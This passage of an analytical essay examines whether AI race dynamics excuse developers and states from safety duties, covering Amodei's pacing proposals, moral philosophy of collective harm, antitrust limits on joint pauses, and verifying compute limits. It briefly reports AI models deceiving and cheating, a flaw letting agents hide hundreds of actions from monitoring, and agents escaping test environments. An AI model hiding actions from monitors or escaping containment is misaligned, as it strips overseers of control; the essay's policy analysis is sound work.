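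Amodei had seen little point in calls for a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from them, and he believed that even one or two extra years of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

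1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
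3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying what the other side does.

Anthropic's unilateral commitment covered only the embedded evaluators, and it left limits on speed to agreements with others. Hosting outside evaluators takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it need not slow a company down, so the original commitment did little to weaken Anthropic's competitive position. The commitment is valuable because, if evaluators can confirm that a company has paused, they remove one of the obstacles that kept anyone from matching OpenAI in September.

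OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and pledged to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. xAI's head, Elon Musk, replied only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Hassabis also expressed support. None of the three promised in reply to build more slowly.

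The evaluators have since begun work. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and a month later METR reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had carried out a pilot review at OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evaluators who cannot check repairs are still some way from the position Amodei described. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

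Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for a law, including a waiting period before a new frontier model may work on its successors. Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of 14 days, which exempts safety work. That is about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei, its chief executive, wants Congress to require of every developer. The difference is a rare numerical clue to how much restraint a company thinks it can accept when its rivals have promised none, though Amodei says Anthropic's period may grow.

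### China, and whether rivals are the real reason

Amodei does not want an American slowdown to let China take the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he favours restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another developer's model. In November he estimated that American models were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The controls are meant to preserve that lead so that American companies can use some of the time to work on safety.

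*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard considers it unclear how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, since factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

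The plan also asks China to cooperate while others hold back its industry. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. A Chinese official who read it that way would have little reason to trust an offer of joint restraint. Chip controls may give American companies time for safety work, but they can make the plan's international step harder.

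Amodei has described the role of rivals in different ways. In January 2026 he agreed with Hassabis that he would favour a pause if every competitor joined. In November he called stopping or pausing both "infeasible and undesirable", and gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. A pause that included China would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause by everyone. If he would not, Anthropic has reasons besides competition to continue, and a promise from its rivals to stop would not be enough to make it stop.

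### Do the leaders gain from a slowdown?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, suspects that calls for stricter safety help the leading developers keep their lead, because they would write the standards for everyone else. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports his criticism, along with doubts about whether antitrust law allows rivals to slow down together. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objects similarly to Amodei's proposed law. He thinks that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, and that Amodei has not explained who would keep the regulators honest.

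Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for safety. He also describes a "race to the top", in which good practice at one company pushes others to improve. When new employees join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and he has an interest in it being believed. His position on the law is easier to check. According to Mowshowitz, he opposes a federal law that would prevent states from passing stricter ones, and does not want compliance with safety rules to protect companies from being sued. A company that mainly wanted to write light rules for itself would probably ask for the opposite.

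Whether the leaders gain depends on the kind of slowdown. A delay that one company takes alone lets its rivals catch up, so Gomez's objection does not explain Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos or postpone its next model. If every developer had to wait 60 days, the order would stay roughly the same, and the leader would keep its customers with less effort. But under a fixed limit on how capable models may become, the followers could keep improving until they reached it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such common limits in November, to stay in place until developers can monitor their models well enough. Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A limit just above OpenAI's best model would barely restrict the company for now, while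 one below it would require OpenAI to stop first.

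## Does a race excuse a state or a firm from a safety duty?

Companies and governments that refuse to hold back because of a race usually add that they would do so if it helped. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace, and American officials say much the same about China. Their reasoning has three premises:

1. A duty to hold back binds a competitor only if holding back makes a difference.
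2. If one competitor holds back, another will soon build the same system.
3. Holding back is costly and may hand the lead to someone less careful.

The conclusion is that the competitor has no duty to hold back. That makes the argument a justification, which needs stronger support than an excuse. Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies deserving blame for it, while someone who offers a justification denies that it was wrong.

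The last two premises also conflict. If a rival will build the same system with the same results, it hardly matters who builds it, and holding back would be useless. But if the rival is more reckless, it matters a great deal who builds it, and holding back would be harmful. People who defend racing therefore have to decide which they believe.

### If I don't, someone else will

Jonathan Glover examined the first possibility in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country should not do this research but says, correctly, that someone else would take the job. Most people distrust this defence because it would excuse almost anything, even contract killing, since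 someone else would always be willing to do it. But Glover thinks it is hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

A common reply to those who use the race as an excuse is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover doesn't think this question helps, because a state in a balance of terror might reason that the world would be better if everyone disarmed, disarm alone, and be destroyed. A developer can likewise say that it has to respond to how its actual rivals behave.

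It is more useful to ask whether the act makes no difference or only a small one. Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each eat one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is answerable for a fraction of the total. He contrasts this with an election, where a vote that does not change the winner may have no effect on the result.

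*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) gives a similar case about doing good. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will serve them all. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint more, too little to notice, but each person should still pour. A later draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), adds a variant in which the cart is already full. Another pint would overflow, so there is no reason to add it.

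A developer's excuse therefore depends on whether its release adds to the harm that rivals already cause. It may add nothing by giving out weapon instructions that a rival's chatbot already provides, but it usually adds to accidents, fraud and break-ins, even if nobody can trace a particular loss to a particular release.

The developer might also reply that the chance that it will affect a catastrophe is too small to count. Parfit answers with the example of nuclear engineers. It may be reasonable for them to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million people, because the expected number of deaths is then one. If a careless release could cause a disaster on that scale, even a small reduction in its probability is worth having.

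### Two shots and one death

The hardest cases are those in which each act makes no difference, given what others do. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, since he would have died anyway. Parfit said in 1984 that each acts wrongly because the two together harm him. On that view, if two developers each release a model capable of causing the same catastrophe, neither could excuse itself by saying the other would have caused it anyway.

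Petersson (2018), in *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, argues that this answer depends on the wrong comparison. If the two had not both fired, one of them might still have fired, and the man would still be dead. Parfit himself had withdrawn the answer by 1988. He thought instead that we should judge each person by the expected effects of their own act, given what they have reason to believe about the other.

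The change seems to help the developer, but only partly. Parfit pictures outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. Two people who have both made the worse choice may be in what he calls a flat valley, where neither can climb out alone but trying does no harm. Each should then try if there is even the slightest chance that the other will too. Or they may be on a lower peak, where a step by only one of them makes the outcome worse, so each needs to know what the other will do.

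If holding back alone would make things neither better nor worse, the developers are in a flat valley, and a small chance that a rival will follow is reason enough to hold back. A developer who rejects this conclusion has to claim that holding back alone would make things worse. Parfit notes that even a small loss from acting alone can turn the valley into a lower peak, where this claim is true. The argument for racing therefore depends mostly on its third premise, about losses and careless rivals, and much less on the claim that one competitor's choice makes no difference.

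The number of competitors matters too. Kagan (2011) describes a puzzle in which a bad result follows if enough people act in some way, yet no one person's act seems to make a difference, whatever the others do. Such cases usually involve large numbers of people. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and a leading developer that waits changes at least when a system appears and usually what its rivals know.

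Glover answers the weapons scientist by looking for side effects of this kind. A scientist who refuses the job can do more useful research and campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. A refusal on principle may also make the work less respectable among colleagues. Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough, for example if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and could find no other work. But he adds that it would have mattered a great deal if someone like Bertrand Russell had acted differently. A leading AI company is more like Russell than the obscure scientist, because governments, investors and rivals watch what it does.

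### How much time does waiting buy?

The developer in the earlier example could release a new model now, while its rival will have a comparable one in three months. If the developer waits six months and the rival doesn't wait, the public goes three months without any model of this kind. The delay is therefore worth something, even though another developer will soon build the same system.

Suppose each untested model causes two serious incidents a month, and six months of testing would prevent them all. If the developer releases now and the rival follows in three months, the two models cause 18 incidents in the first half-year. If the developer waits and its would-be customers do without, there are only the rival's 6. If those customers all go to the rival and double its incidents, there are 12. The developer's wait prevents between a third and two-thirds of the incidents, even though the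 rival builds the same system and doesn't test it.

How much waiting reduces the risk of a single catastrophe depends on where the danger comes from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a state risk, which grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation, from a step risk, which comes with a particular transition. If the danger is that someone will misuse an available model, each month without the model removes a month of exposure. If the danger comes from first switching on a system that nobody can control, a three-month delay only postpones it, unless someone uses the time to make the step safer. A company that waits without doing any safety work or sharing what it learns with the rival that will take the step may reduce the risk very little.

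The premise also treats the rival's timetable as fixed, although followers' progress depends on leaders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report an argument that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it, partly because followers can copy. A leader that holds back therefore gives its followers less to copy, although people often cite copying as a reason to hurry. A rival that is three months behind a published model might be six months or more behind an unpublished one. The size of this effect depends on how much of the leader's knowledge leaks out anyway through theft, departing staff and research papers.

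The events around ChatGPT support both sides. Anthropic says in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint had delayed such chatbots by some months at most, which fits the premise. But OpenAI's release then changed other companies' plans. Google's managers declared a "code red" and announced a competing chatbot within about ten weeks, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. If one company's release can lead others to release sooner, its restraint can presumably keep them on their slower schedules for longer.

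There is less evidence that a company's restraint leads others to stop. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was too short and too little known to test this. But if a company's rivals are hurrying because they expect it to hurry, it cannot treat their haste as fixed. Parfit makes a related point about two people who each do the best they can, given what the other has done. Each treats the other's choice as part of the circumstances, but when they ask what they should do together, neither choice is a given, and they may find that together they have done worse than they could have.

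### Everyone thinks they are the careful one

The third premise applies to a competitor that really is safer than the rest. If that competitor stops, customers, talent and influence go to companies that take fewer precautions, and the world may be worse off.

Several competitors justify racing by saying that their rivals are less careful, which weakens the excuse. Elon Musk has said he helped to found OpenAI in 2015 because he thought Google took too little interest in safety. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. In 2023 Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, started xAI. Each founder may have been sincere, but if four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are mistaken. A company with no better evidence than its rivals should suspect that it is one of the three. By starting new companies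 in response to rivals they considered careless, the founders also added competitors to the race.

States have the same difficulty. American officials fear what a Chinese dictatorship would do with superintelligence, while Chinese officials warn of an American monopoly. There are good reasons to trust a country with courts and elections more than one without them, mainly because we can expect it to use an obedient AI less cruelly. Those reasons don't show that its engineers are more likely to keep the AI under control.

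Outsiders can sometimes check who is more careful. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025. No company received more than a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. The institute has its own views on how companies should behave, so its grades are not neutral. If they are roughly right, Anthropic could claim to be more careful than its rivals, but it could not claim that its lead makes the race safe.

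A company that relies on this premise also has to stay careful. If it cites its better testing as a reason to remain at the front, it cannot drop that testing to stay there. At most, the premise excuses the company from waiting so long that it loses the lead. The company still has to take every precaution that makes its leadership worth having.

Philosophers disagree about whether a good agent should ever do a dangerous thing to keep a worse agent from doing it. Glover discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. His hosts offer to free nineteen of them if he shoots the other one himself. Glover thinks he should accept, and that refusing to keep one's hands clean can be self-indulgence that harms other people. Williams thought the answer less obvious, because what people themselves do matters to them, as well as what happens. Even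 on Glover's view, the traveller's case is much clearer than that of a frontier AI developer. The traveller knows what the soldiers will do and did nothing to cause the situation, whereas the developer can only guess what its rivals will do, and they are reacting partly to its own products.

### Unable, or unwilling to pay?

When company leaders say they "can't" slow down, they may mean that they are unable to, that it would achieve nothing or that the sacrifice would be too great. The efficacy condition concerns the first of these, and a company that controls its own computers is able to stop training a model, as OpenAI and Anthropic both showed in 2026. Their directors can't easily blame the law either, since American courts generally give directors wide discretion over business decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a public purpose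 alongside profit.

In most cases, then, the real complaint is that the duty is too burdensome. A heavy burden can limit a duty. We do not expect a passer-by to drown while saving a stranger. But the burden usually counts for less when the duty is not to endanger others. A chemical company must not pour poison into a river, even if its competitors do so and proper disposal would ruin it. If releasing an untested model is like that, the developer must bear a large loss before it can complain that the duty is too burdensome.

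The law offers a rough guide to how much pressure excuses a wrong. In English criminal law, duress generally requires a threat of death or serious injury, and even that is no defence to murder. A firm's fear of losing customers falls far short of this standard. A state that fears conquest has a stronger case, and international law lets states plead necessity for breaking some obligations. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, breaking the obligation must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of other states. A state that helped to create the situation cannot plead necessity. These conditions apply to breaches of international obligations, so they do not settle what a state owes its own citizens. They are still useful for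 testing a government's claim that a race left it no choice, particularly if its own speeches helped to start the race.

### When others do less than their share

Suppose all developers ought to test for six months, and only one does. Philosophers disagree about whether the one that complies must then do more, though they have mostly debated this question about aid to people in need. Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), objects to moral theories that demand more of those who comply when others do not. On his view, each of us owes only what we would owe if everybody did their part.

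This limit does not justify a developer in doing nothing. It caps the developer's duty at a fair share, and others' failures do not lower that share. If the fair share was six months of testing when everyone was expected to test, it cannot fall to zero because a rival tests for only one month.

But a race complicates the idea of a fair share, because the same act costs more when others do not join in. Suppose a six-month wait would cost a developer $100 million in delayed sales if every developer waited, but $1 billion if it waited alone. If we measure its share by cost, as Murphy's concern with demands suggests, and the cost rises evenly with time, a developer waiting alone would owe only about 18 days. Anthropic's own waiting period is likewise a fraction of the one that Amodei wants a law to require of everyone, though Anthropic has not defended it as a fair share.

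There are two reasons not to rely on this calculation. The first is that Murphy's principle is about beneficence, the duty to help others, while a developer that tests its own model is mainly avoiding harming others. His principle fits extra tasks better, such as paying to defend hospitals against attacks by criminals who use a rival's model. The second is that the limit may be unfair. *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008), a philosophy blog post, points out that people in desperate need should not have to suffer for others' moral failings either, and that their suffering is much worse than the burden of helping them. The same argument could apply to the people whom an unsafe AI might harm.

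Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, accepts part of each position. We must take up the slack that others leave, but they treat us unfairly by leaving it. Finley calls this unfairness "burden dumping", and it is separate from the wrong they do to the people they fail to help. On this account, a careful developer has a grievance against a careless one and might fairly ask for compensation. But it has no such grievance against the public, so the unfairness doesn't justify exposing the public to more risk.

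Views differ on whether the state may force anyone to take up slack. Writing about refugee protection, Stemplowska defends an enforceable duty to do so under certain conditions. Others believe that justice requires only a fair share and that anything beyond it is a humanitarian obligation no one should enforce. For AI, an enforceable duty would allow a government to charge careful companies for a common defence against careless foreign ones, whereas on the other view it could not make them contribute more than their fair share.

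In practice, a company can only partly make up for a rival's neglect of safety. If one donor gives nothing, another can give twice as much, but no amount of testing by one developer makes its rival's model safe. A developer can still publish its safety methods, help smaller companies use them, or repair software that a rival's agents might attack. Glover compares voting with pushing a car. If one person doesn't vote, nobody else finds it harder to vote, but if one person stops pushing a car uphill, the others have to push harder. A developer that cuts its testing is like the person who stops pushing, because it makes careful testing harder for everyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's essay, adds that some people would call it unfair not to do one's part even if this burdened no one.

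### Duties that survive the argument

Even if all three premises were true, they would excuse a state or firm only from the duty to hold back. Other safety duties are less of a burden and do not depend on whether a rival does the same.

A company that discloses its safety test results gives buyers, regulators and researchers information they can use immediately. It can leave out the full abilities of its models, since revealing them might tempt a rival in a close race to cut corners. Incident reports are useful for the same reason. If agents escape from one company's test environment, every other developer needs to know how. The report may embarrass the company, but the embarrassment is no worse when its rivals are moving fast.

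The argument supports a duty to seek joint rules. If holding back alone is too great a sacrifice because others will not do it, a common rule makes the sacrifice much smaller. In 1984 Parfit wrote that someone who does the best available act may still fail to do what they ought to do, if they could have persuaded their group to do something better. His change of mind does not undermine this point, because persuading others is itself an individual act with its own effects. A company that says it would accept a rule for everyone should therefore be willing to say which rule, and its lobbyists should not oppose that rule.

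Competitors still have a duty not to exaggerate the race, too, because talk of a race can help to start one, and describing a rival's progress accurately does not slow a company down.

### Four agents

A duty to delay, if there is one, applies most clearly to a firm that is a year ahead of everyone else, because that firm can hardly use the race as an excuse. It could test for six months and still be six months ahead, and the public would not be exposed to an untested model during that time. Its only truthful excuse is that it might be wrong about its lead. In that case, it should try to find out how far behind its rivals are, and shorten the wait if it learns that one has caught up.

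Once the leader has released a new capability, a firm that is behind can no longer keep it from the world, so that part of the firm's duty lapses. The firm must still test its own model, because that model can cause accidents too. A follower also affects how much time the leader has. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A follower could make a more modest promise not to overtake a leader that has stopped for safety. It would give up little by doing so until it was able to take the lead, when the promise would be most valuable and most tempting to break.

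The argument that restraint makes no difference because a rival would step in is weaker for a state that can bind all of its own firms than for any one of those firms. Only foreign competitors could then take the place of a cautious developer. If Amodei is right that Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind American ones, the US government could require six months of testing and American companies would probably keep a smaller lead. The country could still lose sales and some military advantage, and the government may weigh those losses.

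A state without a frontier developer can't delay AI development by holding back, but it may still have considerable power in other ways. The Netherlands is home to the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and any country can set conditions on the AI systems its hospitals and schools buy. Persson and Hedlund argue that an agent's ability can change. If an agent is too weak for a responsibility it ought to bear, someone may have a duty to increase its ability, and governments may have to enable others to act. Small states could hire testers together or demand a place in negotiations. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, sponsored the 1961 UN resolution that prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such a state can't prevent a race by itself, but others have little reason to suspect that it is proposing limits in order to win.

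### How a duty disappears

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied a similar problem in the clothing industry. A factory manager who is asked to improve dangerous conditions says the big brands would switch to a cheaper supplier. The brands have competitors too, and the local government fears that strict enforcement would drive investors away. Each of them faces real pressure, but that does not make the workers any safer.

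In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust process shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, usually by acting together with others. She thought looking for one culprit was a poor way to deal with such structures. Their shares of responsibility depend on their power over the process, how much they gain from it, their interest in changing it and their ability to organise. By these tests, the leading developers and the American government have large shares of the responsibility for changing the AI race. The developers' employees and investors have smaller shares, as do the people at risk, who have the strongest interest in change.

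Young wanted to separate this responsibility from blame because she thought accusations make people defensive. In her foreword to the book, Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep failing to take up such a responsibility must at some point become blameworthy, since otherwise they could ignore it forever. Her objection applies especially to AI companies and governments, which are few, well informed and powerful, unlike most shoppers who buy cheap shirts.

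An AI developer may say that only a common rule would work and that its government should make one. The government answers that a rule would let China win, so China would have to agree first. Chinese officials can reply that American companies are ahead and should slow down first. Companies and the government can also pass the duty back and forth within the United States. OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September 2026, and later that month the White House Accord made every company responsible for its own safety.

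Each of these speakers may be right that someone else is better placed to act, but they are wrong to infer that they have no duty until the other party acts. Assigning a duty to another agent does not mean that the agent has accepted it, and the danger remains in the meantime. On Young's account, the responsibility was shared from the start, so no one could transfer all of it to someone else.

A developer can ask its government to act without abandoning its own duty. But if responsibility requires influence, as Persson and Hedlund hold, the developer must also give the government the means to act. A company that asks a government to regulate its models but refuses to let officials examine them is passing on the duty while keeping the power needed to fulfil it. The developer should also say what it will do until the rule exists, even if that is less than the rule would require. Otherwise its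 request commits it to nothing and can serve as a reason to wait indefinitely.

The government can avoid using the race as a blanket excuse by separating the safety duties that might lose its country the lead from those that would not. It does not need China's consent to require incident reports, protect employees who reveal dangers or make companies secure their models against theft, and securing models would even help to preserve a lead. It may reasonably want to know what China would do before it imposes a long compulsory delay. But then it has to make China a specific offer and find a way to check the answer, because it cannot know that China would refuse to hold back if it has never asked.

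## What could bring rivals to accept safety duties together?

Competitors may refuse a safety duty even when they would all prefer to be careful. They may fear falling behind, distrust one another's promises, or worry that an agreement would be illegal. They may also share the competition norm and believe that serious competitors don't hold back. No single arrangement removes all of these obstacles.

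### Common rules inside one country

A law that requires every developer to test for six months removes the fear of falling behind a domestic rival. A careful company then only has to trust the regulator to catch cheats. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of Askell and colleagues' research, gives an example from electronics. An EU directive barred manufacturers from using lead solder in products sold in Europe. A company that complied had little to fear from one that did not, because the other could not sell its products there.

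A domestic safety rule, like the EU's AI Act, also binds foreign companies that want to enter the market. But the most dangerous work on an AI model may happen before anyone sells it, and a foreign developer can train a model for its own research or its country's army without ever entering the market. OpenAI warned that ordinary regulation may work less well for AI, because the technology changes quickly and developers know much more than regulators. A domestic rule therefore works best if officials can examine models inside the company, and if foreign developers are too far behind to take the lead while the rule delays domestic companies.

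An industry can also set up its own regulator. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American power companies created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results within the industry. The accident at one plant had damaged public trust in all of them, so each company had a selfish interest in the others' safety. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply over the next two decades, though the federal regulator had also become stricter. The system still missed things, and in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor.

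Most of these power companies were regional monopolies, so a cautious one did not lose customers to a careless one. Frontier developers would also share the damage from a rival's disaster, but they compete for sales. A private regulator without legal backing would therefore find it harder to make them comply.

### What firms may do together

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists ways for developers to cooperate directly. They could test one another's models, share safety methods and reports of incidents and near misses, pool computing power for safety work and set technical standards. They could also agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

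Some rival AI companies already cooperate on safety. Six large companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement, but it has published few details. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Felstead notes that they tested only models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect a release.

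Antitrust law, which protects competition, is the main legal obstacle to rivals accepting safety duties together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". American courts treat a plain agreement to fix prices, divide a market or restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which compares the good and bad effects on competition. Joint testing would probably survive that comparison, but a joint pause is riskier because it restricts output.

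In a 2023 paper, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme for such pauses. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and on similar models, and other developers then do the same. They all resume work once suitable precautions are in place. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each.

| Version | What binds the developers | Antitrust risk |
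|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | High, because they agree to restrict output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | Uncertain, though objective tests may help |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the law requires the pause |

The voluntary version with the least legal risk also does the least to reduce distrust, because no rival has promised anything. The same trade-off affects OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI and start assisting it. Felstead argues that OpenAI could stop on its own, but assisting the other project would presumably need that project's consent, and the two steps together might amount to an agreement to restrict output.

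Even the rule of reason may not protect an agreement to pause AI development. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous designs. The Court refused to consider that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Developers who argued that competition itself makes AI dangerous would be making a similar claim.

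Felstead surveys several ways to reduce the legal risk:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees many research ventures the rule of reason and lets them limit damages. The act excludes output restrictions, so he suggests a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, temporary and open to review.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about frontier risks, as it did for cybersecurity threats in 2015. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that covers information and assistance but does not mention pauses.
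- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, and include a safe harbour for AI safety.
- A group of developers could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which says how the department may respond.

Legislation would give the firmest protection. Guidance is quicker, but a later administration can change it, and it does not stop private parties from suing. The companies would also need some protection for what they tell each other. Disclosing when a pause began and how long it will last is close to sharing release dates, which can help competitors collude, so an embedded evaluator may be a safer source of this information than the company itself.

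There are good reasons to keep any antitrust exemption narrow. Developers might agree on a minimum price for their safest models and say that it pays for research, or one might take business customers and the other consumers. Felstead would keep both arrangements illegal. He also doubts that most safety cooperation breaks the law now, and thinks that much of what deters companies is uncertainty about the law. Anthropic asked for official guidance in 2024 and tested models with OpenAI a year later without any change in the law. Antitrust therefore explains the lack of a joint pause better than it explains a failure to share test methods. A company that blames antitrust can show it is sincere by asking for a review letter.

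### Two states limit a training run

An agreement among American firms would not bind Chinese firms. The American and Chinese governments could bind both groups if each agreed to a shared limit on the condition that the other keeps to it. This would remove the fear of falling behind the other country, but only if each government can detect cheating before it produces a large lead.

Suppose the United States and China agree to forbid any training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations. Suppose also that an advanced chip does 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second and uses two kilowatts of power with its share of the cooling, which is roughly right for recent chips. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach the limit in 116 days and draw 200 megawatts, about as much as 160,000 American homes. Each state would have to be able to observe:

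- how many advanced chips the other has, and where they are
- what the chips at each large site are doing, in enough detail to recognise a training run and measure its size
- whether any large site is missing from the list

Factory and sales records help inspectors count chips. To check what the chips are used for, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that they occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training record that accounts for the snapshot. Inspectors could check a random sample of chips. If a state secretly used 5 per cent of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip used for that run. If it used 1 per cent, inspectors would have to check about 300 for the same chance. This assumes that the state cannot falsify the snapshots,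 which is hard to guarantee when it owns the chips and has years to study them.

Sampling declared chips cannot reveal a secret site. To find one, a state would depend on satellite images, electricity data, missing chips, spies and employees who talk. A site with 500,000 chips would need a gigawatt of power and would be very hard to hide. A site with 100,000 would be easier to hide, particularly in a country that makes its own chips and does not let foreigners count them.

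How far ahead a cheater could get depends on how many chips it uses and how long it goes undetected. The table assumes that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing fourfold a year before the agreement, the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2010 to 2024. It converts the cheater's extra computing power into months of progress at that pace.

| How a state cheats | When the other state finds out | Size of run, compared with the limit | Lead |
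|---|---|---|---|
| Continues a declared run on 100,000 chips | A month after it passes the limit | 1.3 times | 2 months |
| Continues a declared run on 500,000 chips | A month after it passes the limit | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| Trains at a secret site with 100,000 chips | After a year | 3.2 times | 10 months |
| Trains at a secret site with 500,000 chips | After a year | 16 times | 2 years |

Weekly checks would cut the seven-month lead to about two months. The other state could also catch up by matching the smaller secret run in 73 days, if it had 500,000 chips ready. Keeping such a reserve makes joining the agreement safer, but it would also let the state break the agreement quickly.

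A limit on calculations also becomes less effective as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, two years into an agreement, a training run at the limit would produce a model as good as one that would have needed eight times as much computing power at the start. The states would have to lower the limit regularly or add tests of what the models can do. Reinforcement learning makes the limit harder to enforce too, because much of it consists of a model generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

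False alarms could also end an agreement. If monitoring wrongly indicated a breach once in a hundred months on average, and any such alarm ended the agreement, there would be a 45 per cent chance of collapse within five years. The states would need a way to ask questions and request an inspection before either one withdrew.

Arms control history gives some support to limits that states can check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the others' territory. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining. A limit on only very large AI training runs would be closer to the test ban than a limit on any dangerous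 AI research, which would be closer to the biological weapons convention.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

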